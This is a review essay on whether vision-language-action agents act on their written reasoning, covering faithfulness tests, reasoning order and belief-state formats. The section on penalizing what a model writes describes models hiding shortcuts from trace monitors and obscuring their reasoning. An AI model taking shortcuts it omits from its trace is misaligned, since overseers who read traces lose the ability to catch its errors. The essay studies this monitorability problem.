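When an agent chooses a move, its input includes both its reasoning trace and the image. It can describe the board correctly and still choose its move from the image alone. A false description may do no harm if the agent ignores it in the same way. Some errors are harmless even if the agent relies on its trace. For example, placing a distant box three cells away instead of two doesn't change which way to walk first.

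An agent's action can match its reasoning without depending on it, because the image may have produced both. Testing whether the action depends on the reasoning requires changing the reasoning while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing the image, the trace or both

The main tests come from two 2023 studies of language models. Turpin and colleagues altered prompts to nudge a model toward a particular answer, and found that its explanations often did not mention the nudge. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or adding a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed.

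For an agent that sees images, the two kinds of change combine into a two-by-two design. Suppose that the target is always just beyond the box, so the right move is toward the box:

| | Trace places the box below | Trace places the box to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows the box below | Down | Down if the agent follows the image, Left if it follows the trace |
| Image shows the box to the left | Left if the agent follows the image, Down if it follows the trace | Left |

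If the agent follows the image in both mismatched cases, the description doesn't affect its move, so correcting a false description wouldn't correct the move. If the agent follows the trace, false descriptions cause bad moves, and training it to describe the board accurately should directly improve its play. An agent may also use both, and its move probabilities then show how much each affects its choice. An agent that makes the same move in all four cases depends on neither the image nor the trace, like the robot that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing.

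The substituted trace should not name a move, because the agent could copy that move. If the agent writes a new plan after its description is changed, the test measures the description's whole effect on the action, including any effect through the plan. Keeping the old plan limits the test to what the description adds beyond the plan.

### A false trace in a driving model

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, changed the model's reasoning trace while keeping the image the same. They worked with driving models at the carmaker Li Auto. These vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into movements. In one task, the model sees an underground parking garage and decides which way to go to reach a destination such as the exit. In the other, it plots five points of a path toward a target such as a parked car.

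One kind of false trace was the same text for every picture. In the navigation task, this text described a right-turn exit sign and ended with the conclusion that the car should turn right. The other kind was the model's own trace with the direction words reversed.

| Trace before the decision | Navigation score (F1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| Its own, with directions reversed | 16.8% | 1.88 m |
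| One fixed trace for every picture | 11.8% | 2.00 m |

The navigation decisions clearly depended on the trace, but perhaps only on its last line. Both false navigation traces stated the decision, so the model could have produced these results by copying it. Lin and colleagues argue that the reversed traces rule out copying because their scene descriptions still fitted the picture. But the words that were reversed included the decision, so the model could still have copied it.

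If anything, the reversed traces suggest that the descriptions had little effect on the model's actions. One trace still mentions a left-turn elevator sign and then concludes that the car should turn right. The low score means the model usually followed such conclusions, although the picture and much of the text supported the opposite action. A verbal world model consists of the description and the prediction, and this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. The researchers could have isolated the description's effect by falsifying the sign in the trace, stopping the trace before the conclusion, and letting the model finish.

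The paths changed much less. The fixed trace sent the car toward the right, where the target is in both of the paper's printed path examples, so the trace may often have been roughly correct. Some path traces also had no direction words to reverse.

A separate measurement doesn't have these problems, because it blanks the trace instead of falsifying it:

trace contribution = ln p(correct decision with the trace) − ln p(correct decision with a blank trace)

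The average was 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for paths, so blanking the trace typically made the correct navigation decision about six times less likely and hardly affected the path.

How much a model relies on its trace also depends on its training. Lin and colleagues trained another navigation model on examples that put the reasoning first half the time and the decision first the other half. When this model reasoned first, its trace contribution was only 0.31, yet it scored 71.7%, almost the same as the 72.1% of the model that always reasoned first. Someone who read the traces and checked the scores could not have told that one model relied on its reasoning much more than the other.

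Replacing the image with a black one made little difference to the mixed model either (0.24). This may be because the image and the trace contain much of the same information, so the model can use one when it loses the other. Changing both at once would test this explanation. The paper announces such an experiment but reports no results.

### Reasoning before or after the decision

A model that writes its decision first cannot base it on the explanation that follows. Lin and colleagues trained models to write in this order, which they call "decide-then-explain", and compared them with models that reasoned first or not at all. They also tried shorter traces that kept only the details relevant to the decision.

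| Output | Navigation score (F1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 73.5% | 1.82 m |
| Reasoning, then decision | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| Decision, then reasoning | 74.5% | 1.80 m |
| Shorter reasoning, then decision | 73.9% | 1.74 m |

The decision-first model did better than the one without reasoning, even though it explained each decision only after making it. The benefit must therefore have come from training, where learning to explain decisions may have taught the model which parts of a scene matter.

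The paper concludes that capable agents should use reasoning as a training aid and decide directly from what they see, but its results are more mixed. The best paths came from placing the shorter reasoning before the decision. Reasoning first also raised the navigation score of the least trained of three driving models from 63.7% to 68.9%, although it lowered the scores of the other two by a little over one point. On 90 robot-arm tasks, reasoning before the decision raised the OpenVLA model's success rate from 62.0% to 67.1%, and reasoning after the decision raised it to 69.2%.

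These comparisons also involve separately trained models, so they don't isolate the effect of the order. The paper announces a test that reverses the order in a model trained to reason first, but gives no results for the driving models. The closest substitute is a test in which only the prompt changed, using two models that answered questions about videos rather than acting. Answering first scored higher in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points.

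Deciding first is also much faster. The driving model's reasoning averaged 130 tokens and a navigation decision took three, so stopping after the decision made the output about 44 times shorter. But when the explanation follows the decision, it comes too late for a supervisor to catch a mistake in the reasoning before the car turns. In a longer task, the explanation would also stay in the agent's history, where it could influence the next decision.

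### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the agent's performance, but that does not guarantee that it is faithful. For example, training on explanations improved the decision-first model's decisions, but its explanations could not have caused those decisions because it wrote them afterward.

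The paper also gives a strict definition of faithfulness. Its driving models write a trace with three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the next maneuver, and the maneuver itself, such as "turn right". The model then plots a path. The trace is strictly faithful if overwriting any step changes any later steps and the path to match, and the model cannot use the image to recover the original action.

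A driving agent can't choose a good path from its verbal reasoning alone. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the curb is, so the agent also has to use the image. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) similarly argues that one sentence of a robot's reasoning may cover many short bursts of movement, so it can be only weakly connected to the movement needed at a given moment.

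Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged their reasoning on 200 samples. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning and the path are only loosely connected. But a model that relies fully on the sentence "turn right" can still learn to turn more smoothly without changing that sentence.

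### Rewarding a trace that hangs together

Overwriting traces throughout training would be impractical, so the team rewarded something easier to measure. They trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, to estimate whether five pairs are consistent:

- the image and the scene description;
- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the maneuver;
- the maneuver and the path;
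- the justification and the path.

The planner earned a reward for an accurate path, a reward for the right format, and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. Because of the logarithms, one bad link lowers the reward sharply. If every probability is 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but if one drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72.

The planner was trained on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of consistency.

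| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces overall, but its path error was about 4% larger than with training for accuracy alone. It did best at making the path match the reasoning, while rewarding the planner for reasoning like an expert did more to make the reasoning match the scene. Gemini graded the traces and also supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from, so some of Pinocchio's advantage may come from the grading. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of its judgments, depending on the pair.

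The paper acknowledges that consistency doesn't prove that the path depended on the words, since a planner could choose a path from the image and write a matching explanation. A faithful trace is certain to pass the five checks only if the agent's reasoning contains no mistakes, though the paper claims that every faithful trace must pass. A planner that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes for that reason is faithful, yet it fails the first check. The score combines faithfulness with accuracy, so you can't tell from a low score which one is missing.

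One comparison method came closer to rewarding the planner for relying on its reasoning. During training, it swapped in reasoning from other examples and used the effect to score the planner's own reasoning. Its traces were consistent 43.9% of the time, almost the same as with a reward for path accuracy alone. This kind of reward apparently does little to make the reasoning match the scene.

### Sixty-six painted hazards

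Foutter and colleagues tested whether faithful reasoning helps in unusual situations by having Gemini add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 road scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo planned to yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio planner wrote that it would brake and then braked.

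The Pinocchio planner's reasoning responded properly to the hazard in 18.2% of scenes, and its path did in 31.8%. In 7.6% of scenes, the path responded and the reasoning correctly gave the hazard as the cause, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but there were so few scenes that the difference is five successes against three.

The overlap is small even for the better planner. Its reasoning responded in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, both would respond in about four scenes by chance, and the planner linked them correctly in five. Both may have responded in other scenes where the reasoning gave the wrong cause. On these unfamiliar images, the planner's path mostly changed without a matching change in its reasoning.

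This test also doesn't separate the influence of the image from that of the trace, because the planner wrote a new trace for the changed image. Testing whether the planner could brake for a cyclist that its trace left out would require a second run with the new image and the trace from the original scene.

### Words follow words more closely than paths do

Lin and colleagues find that a false trace ruins decisions, while Foutter and colleagues find that paths often have little to do with the reasoning. The difference in output type accounts for much of this apparent disagreement. A navigation decision is a few words that were already in the trace, whereas a path is a set of positions, which the trace hardly affected in the Li Auto models.

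The consistency scores show the same pattern. In the German results before reinforcement learning, the stated maneuver matched its justification 95.1% of the time, but the path matched the stated maneuver only 60.1% of the time.

By this reasoning, a Sokoban agent in VAGEN's format probably depends heavily on its plan, because the plan often names the moves that the agent then writes as its answer. Neither driving paper shows whether a plan depends on the state description. The Li Auto models also learned differently, by imitating examples in which the reasoning and the decision always agreed, which trains a model to copy the conclusion of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning gives an agent less incentive to rely on its own text if that text is often false.

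Foutter and colleagues want the reasoning to determine the action, and accept slightly worse paths to get closer to that. Lin and colleagues would rather remove the dependence, because it lets a false sentence cause a wrong turn. An engineer who cares only about performance has some reason to prefer the second approach. But if people supervise the agent by reading its trace, an explanation that cannot have influenced the action is much less useful. Neither paper shows which approach makes driving safer, because both teams scored single predictions and never let the models steer and see the result.

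### Phone agents that write one thing and do another

Agents that operate phones also choose among a few types of action, such as tapping, typing and scrolling, but their reasoning and actions can still disagree. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) calls this a reasoning-execution gap. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) measures it by giving a judge model the agent's reasoning and asking which action should follow. The judge answers several times, and the step counts as inconsistent if the agent's action differs from the judge's most common answer.

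Inconsistent steps were much more likely to fail. In a sample of 108 inconsistent steps, 66 (61.1%) had the wrong type of action, as when a trace calls for typing and the agent scrolls. The paper attributes these errors to poor planning or action selection, and links errors in choosing the target to perception.

The mismatch may not cause the failure, because a difficult screen could cause both. An agent that is unsure what to do might favor one action while writing its trace and another when it acts, since each token it writes is partly random. Forcing the agent to carry out the action in its trace would test this. If the agent then succeeds more often, its traces contained better decisions than the ones it acted on.

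Consistent steps are no proof of dependence, for the same reason that a matching trace and move in Sokoban are not. Nor does a change in accuracy measure it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) found that a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now a very old model, differed from the ordinary version by at most 1.8 points in choosing the right action on a phone. The reasoning might have had no effect, or it might have corrected some actions and spoiled about as many others. (The checker in *World Models in Words* looks for a related mismatch, where a model's answer contradicts its own trace.)

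### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and action. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalizing it whenever its trace mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 90 that it mentioned in its reasoning and 10 that it didn't, and then took 30 of each kind afterwards. The total would have fallen by 40%, but someone monitoring only the written reasoning would see a fall of two-thirds and miss that hidden shortcuts had tripled.

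Rewarding accurate state descriptions doesn't necessarily teach agents to hide things. A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut by not mentioning it, but to describe a changing board reliably, it has to get information about the board from somewhere. The reward also applies to descriptions of the agent's surroundings, not its conduct, so an honest account doesn't lower the reward.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* classes rewards as "in-conflict", "orthogonal" or "aligned" to judge which are risky. In one experiment, a model has to keep track of coin flips while a penalty discourages long reasoning. The task and the penalty conflict because the model tracks the flips in its written reasoning. The model resorts to abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret with confidence.

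A reward for true descriptions is probably aligned with the reward for playing well when an agent needs the truth to play well, but the details of the scoring can create a conflict. In FrozenLake, VAGEN's judge is instructed to reject a true prediction that the player will fall into a hole if the prediction doesn't also mention the goal. This rule has the same flaw as a penalty for mentioning shortcuts, because the agent loses reward for writing down an unwelcome fact and can avoid the loss by leaving the fact out, without changing its moves.

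Even a perfectly fair judge would reward only accuracy. An agent could learn to describe the board correctly in one field but choose its moves from the image. Its traces would then become more accurate but less faithful. Researchers could detect this by replacing the agent's descriptions with false ones before and after training. If the replacements changed fewer moves after training, the agent would be relying less on its descriptions.

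## Would a world model in another form track the environment better?

In the VAGEN paper, Wang and colleagues show one Sokoban board in several forms. One is a sentence that places the box "to the right of the player". Another gives coordinates, with the player at [0,0] and the box at [1,1], so the box is diagonal from the player, which the sentence leaves out.

Shape is also hard to describe in words. It takes a paragraph to describe the outline of a half-unfolded sheet of paper that someone could see at a glance. A sentence also tends to state only one possibility, like the robot's note that the mug is in the living room.

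However, words let a model use what it has learned from a vast amount of text, and a supervisor can compare a sentence with a scene without any tools. Vagueness can also help accuracy. A model that is unsure of the box's position by one square can still correctly write "to the right", but it might get the exact coordinates wrong.

### Sentences, coordinates and symbols

Wang and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter model to write its description and prediction in three forms: ordinary sentences, a list of coordinates, and a grid of symbols. The scores are success rates.

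| Form | Sokoban | FrozenLake | PrimitiveSkill (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Symbol grid | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |

Sentences were clearly the best format in Sokoban. In the robot task, coordinates led by only three points, and the whole lead came from one of four subtasks, although the paper's abstract calls structured formats "essential for high-precision manipulation". If each subtask had eight test cases, that lead is one more success in 32.

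Coordinates were also easy to produce in the robot task, because the agent could copy them from the list in its prompt. In Sokoban the agent had to work them out from the picture, which Wang and colleagues think the model did poorly. They could have tested this by listing the positions in the Sokoban prompt as well. If coordinates had then worked as well as sentences, the problem would have been how the model read positions from the picture, and a model that reads boards better might do well with either form.

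### Reasoning with generated pictures

In January 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance asked when a model should draw the next state instead of describing it. Their study, *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, treats a chain of thought as alternating between reasoning steps and states of the world, and proves a limit on the error in the final answer:

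answer error ≤ reasoning errors + world-modelling errors

A model that never writes or draws the state avoids the world-modelling errors, but its reasoning gets harder because it has to keep track of everything silently. Explicit states make the next step more predictable by a limited amount:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ the smaller of (what the states reveal about the world, what the next step needs to know about it)

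A vague sentence contains too little information, but a detailed picture may include details that the next step doesn't need, such as the texture of a wall. Each extra detail is also another chance for error.

The argument also rests on prior knowledge. The internet has many videos of people folding paper but few written accounts of where each crease ends up, so a model trained on both should need less practice to draw an unfolded sheet than to describe one.

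The researchers tested this with BAGEL, an open model that produces both text and images. They trained separate versions on worked examples with no explicit states, with states written as text (coordinates or symbol grids), or with generated pictures.

| Task | What the model must work out | Did pictures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | The holes in a sheet once it is unfolded | Yes |
| Object manipulation | The layout after several changes to a scene | Yes |
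| Ball tracking | Which hole a bouncing ball enters | Yes |
| Cube stacks | The view from an unseen side | Yes |
| Real rooms | Where things are, given a few photographs | On two of six kinds of question |
| Maze | A path to the goal | No |
| Sokoban | The moves that solve the puzzle | No |

In paper folding, the version that drew pictures needed less than a quarter of the training examples to match the version that wrote symbol grids. In the room photographs, pictures raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object was relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on questions about where a region was. Accuracy fell slightly on the other four kinds of question, so the overall score rose only from 34.8% to 38.4%.

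The cube task also let the states themselves be checked. Even when colour was ignored, the symbol grids were almost never right, while more than half of the pictures were. A program checked the grids by matching text and Gemini 3 Pro judged the pictures, so one test may have been stricter. Still, about half of the cases only required the model to mirror a view it already had.

Weak verbal skills in BAGEL don't seem to explain the gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is built on the same language model, did about as well as BAGEL when trained on the same text examples. Reinforcement learning improved every version but did not close the gap.

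However, only paper folding and cube stacks give evidence that pictures beat explicit descriptions. For ball tracking and object manipulation, the researchers left out the version with explicit descriptions because they judged exact coordinates too difficult for the model. In those two tasks and the one with room photographs, pictures beat reasoning without explicit states.

### When the model needs neither words nor pictures

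Mazes and Sokoban have simple states, usually one or two positions. In the maze, the version that wrote no coordinates performed best by a small margin. To test whether it was still tracking its position, the researchers trained small networks to read the position from BAGEL's internal activations at the points where a placeholder had replaced the coordinates. After BAGEL was trained on mazes, these networks could read the position almost perfectly, even though the worked examples had never contained the coordinates. The lack of a state description in a reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't tracking its position.

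The study also proves that explicit states add no information when the first picture shows everything and each move has only one possible result, because each later state then follows from the start and the moves. Both conditions hold for the maze, but they also hold for the bouncing ball, where pictures did help. The theorem assumes enough data and a capable enough model, so it can't be used to predict which tasks a real model will find hard. Difficulty seems to depend on how much work it takes to derive the next state. Without any special training, Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of the Sokoban puzzles, while the best model on paper folding, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.0%.

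BAGEL answered single questions, so it never received a real next image to compare with the one it had drawn. Its pictures of rooms were sometimes blurred or corrupted. In one published paper-folding example, it drew the unfolded sheet correctly but gave a faulty explanation, so someone reading only the text would have underestimated how well it had solved the problem.

### Keeping track of what is out of view

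A picture of the current view also omits anything outside it. Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026) show this in *StateCraft* with a simulated file browser. When a user deletes a folder's contents, the files should appear in the Trash, which is off screen. Video models whose only memory is past frames can draw a convincing folder containing the wrong files.

StateCraft keeps a separate graph of the folders and their contents. A language model updates the graph after each action, without seeing any pixels, and a video model draws the current view from it. When the simulation returned to a folder after up to 512 actions, the folder's similarity to its first appearance was about 0.9. Models without the graph scored 0.5 to 0.6, close to the score of about 0.5 for two unrelated folders. When Venturoli and colleagues edited an entry in the graph by hand, the picture changed to match in 81% of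 cases. StateCraft simulates an environment and doesn't choose actions, but its results suggest that an agent could keep facts in structured text and use pictures for appearance.

### An exact belief about a tiger

Graphs and pictures don't normally show how likely each of several possibilities is. In the cube task, BAGEL could colour a cube white to mark that it might exist, which gives a range of possible counts but not the probability of each. The Tiger problem, a standard exercise in partial observability, shows why those probabilities matter.

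A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the other door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85. After another, it is

0.85 × 0.85 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average.

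| Sounds so far | Probability of tiger on left | Average result of opening right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

The sentence "the tiger is behind the left door" would be a natural summary after either one sound or two, but the agent should listen again after one and open the right door after two.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this calculation in a program outside the language model. After each action and observation, the program updates the belief with Kaelbling and colleagues' formula. The language model sees only the resulting probabilities and fixed instructions, then picks an action.

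Three GPT-4o agents each played 40 games. One saw only the latest observation, one kept a belief in free text, and one used a calculated belief. The first two opened a door immediately in every game, apparently relying on a single sound at the start, and each won 32 times. The agent with the calculated belief listened an average of 1.45 times per game and won 38 games.

This is a small test, and luck may account for part of the difference. In a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, the agent with the calculated belief won 84%, barely more than the others, which won 80%. According to the paper, only this agent's average score was clearly different from zero, but the published range of −4.41 to 8.24 includes zero. The test also showed little about tracking a belief in words, because an agent that acts on its first turn has nothing to update.

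In a larger task, a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the three agents' scores were too close to separate. The free-text agent had the highest average.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that an agent that sees only the belief is a valid policy for the underlying problem, and they describe it as inheriting the optimality guarantees of classical theory. The proof doesn't establish optimality, because an agent that always opened the left door would also be a valid policy. The calculation makes the belief correct, but how well the agent acts on it depends on the language model. They planned to compare the agent with two classical planners, which need no language model, but ran neither.

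The calculation also requires knowing in advance every possible state, how each action changes it, and how likely each observation is in each state. Each additional machine in the network that could be either vulnerable or secure doubles the number of states. For an agent that sees pictures, the calculation also requires knowing how often the agent misreads them. Repeated looks can share an error, as with the four-legged robot's views from one bad angle, and a program that treats them as independent will assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion.

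### Memories with more than one conclusion

In most open-ended tasks, nobody can list the possible states. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser method, in which the agent's memory keeps several candidate conclusions, each with a score. An agent that stores only one conclusion might record "API X failed" after its calls to an online service keep timing out, then never try the service again and never learn that the trouble was temporary.

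A language model reads each new observation, extracts the conclusions it supports, and rates the strength of the evidence. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises it by a rule called noisy-OR, up to a maximum of 0.99:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of new evidence)

When an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, no matter how much evidence it had. When the agent looks something up, it sees the candidate conclusions and their scores.

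In the tiger problem, the memory's scores can be far from an exact belief. If each sound counts as evidence of strength 0.85, two sounds from the left give "left" a score of 0.98, close to the correct 0.97. A third sound, from the right, should bring the probability of "left" back to 0.85. Instead, the memory's rules cut "left" to 0.25 and add "right" at 0.85, so the agent would now favour the wrong door. The sharp drop makes more sense when observations are reliable and the world changes. If a robot sees the mug in a new room, it should give the old location little weight.

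The tests used only text. In ALFWorld's household tasks, agents succeeded 22.4% of the time without memory and 54.0% with ReadAgent, the best earlier method. With Belief Memory, they succeeded 59.9% of the time using half of the available memories and 58.7% using all of them. Hiding the uncertainty scores when the agent looked up memories cut success to 51.8%, which suggests that the scores were useful. Storing only a single conclusion cut success to 28.7%. That change probably removed more than the uncertainty, because ReadAgent also stores single conclusions and did far better.

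In a test on long conversations, the true conclusion had the highest score in 87.7% of cases as evidence accumulated. The scores are good for ranking, but Liao and colleagues note in their appendix that they are not calibrated probabilities. The method doesn't need a list of states in advance, but it relies on a language model to extract the right conclusions and rate the evidence sensibly, so a misreading can enter the memory with a high score.

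### A belief in 256 numbers

A robot arm needs to track contact, motion and hidden objects many times a second, which would be slow in words. Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026), in *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, give the robot a learned belief vector, a list of 256 numbers that always stays the same length. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the first image once, to set the goal. After that, a separate network updates the belief from the previous belief, the last few images and actions, and the arm's own measurements of position, movement and force:

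new belief = f(old belief, summary of new evidence, random sample)

The function f is a small recurrent network. The random sample lets the model predict several possible futures from one belief instead of averaging them into one. During training, the model has to use the belief to predict features of the next image and of an image five steps later. It also learns to infer the robot's action from two successive beliefs, which favors beliefs that record what the robot can affect.

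In the main test, the robot had to move two objects, and the first disappeared from view once it was in place. A robot with no memory of placing it may try to pick up a similar object again. Over 40 trials, the belief model succeeded 77.5% of the time and the robot model π0 25%. The paper doesn't report whether π0 had the same training data, so comparing variants of the belief model is more informative. Without the belief, the success rate was 32.5%. A simple version of the belief raised it to 57.5%, adding the random sample raised it to 62.5%, and training on features tied to the robot's movements raised it to 77.5%. On a real arm, the full system succeeded in 17 of 25 trials.

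Bagaria and colleagues checked the belief vector only indirectly. Similar beliefs tended to precede similar images (a correlation of 0.78) and similar actions (0.87), but that doesn't establish that the vector encodes where the hidden object is. To test this, they could have trained a small network to read the object's position from the vector, as the Tsinghua and ByteDance researchers did for the maze. This form of belief needs neither a list of states nor their probabilities, but Bagaria's team needed 40,000 simulated robot runs to train it.

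### Accuracy, uncertainty and checking

| Form | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Checking by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Often true but imprecise | Possible in words, rarely in numbers | Easy |
| Coordinates or symbols | Precise, but only as good as the model's reading of the image | Usually a single state | Easy, and a program can do it |
| Generated images | Better than symbols for cube views | Usually a single state | Easy for what is in view |
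| Bayesian calculation | Exact if its probabilities are right | Full | Easy with few states |
| Scored memories | True conclusion usually ranked first | Several candidates with rough scores | Easy to read, though the scores can mislead |
| Learned vector | No direct check against the true state | Several possible futures | Requires tools to decode it |

Nobody has tested all of these forms on the same task, so the accuracy column cannot be used to rank them. They can also be combined. For example, Estimate-Verify-Update carries a verbal belief from turn to turn, and it could store candidates with scores instead of a single account.

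A readable belief helps a supervisor only if the agent acts on it. Faithfulness tests try to establish this for reasoning traces. The Belief-State Engine partly guarantees it, because the language model never sees the earlier observations and has to rely on the probabilities. A designer could impose the same restriction on a verbal world model by withholding the image when the agent chooses its move. A Sokoban agent that had written only that the box was "below" would then not know whether to go down once or twice.
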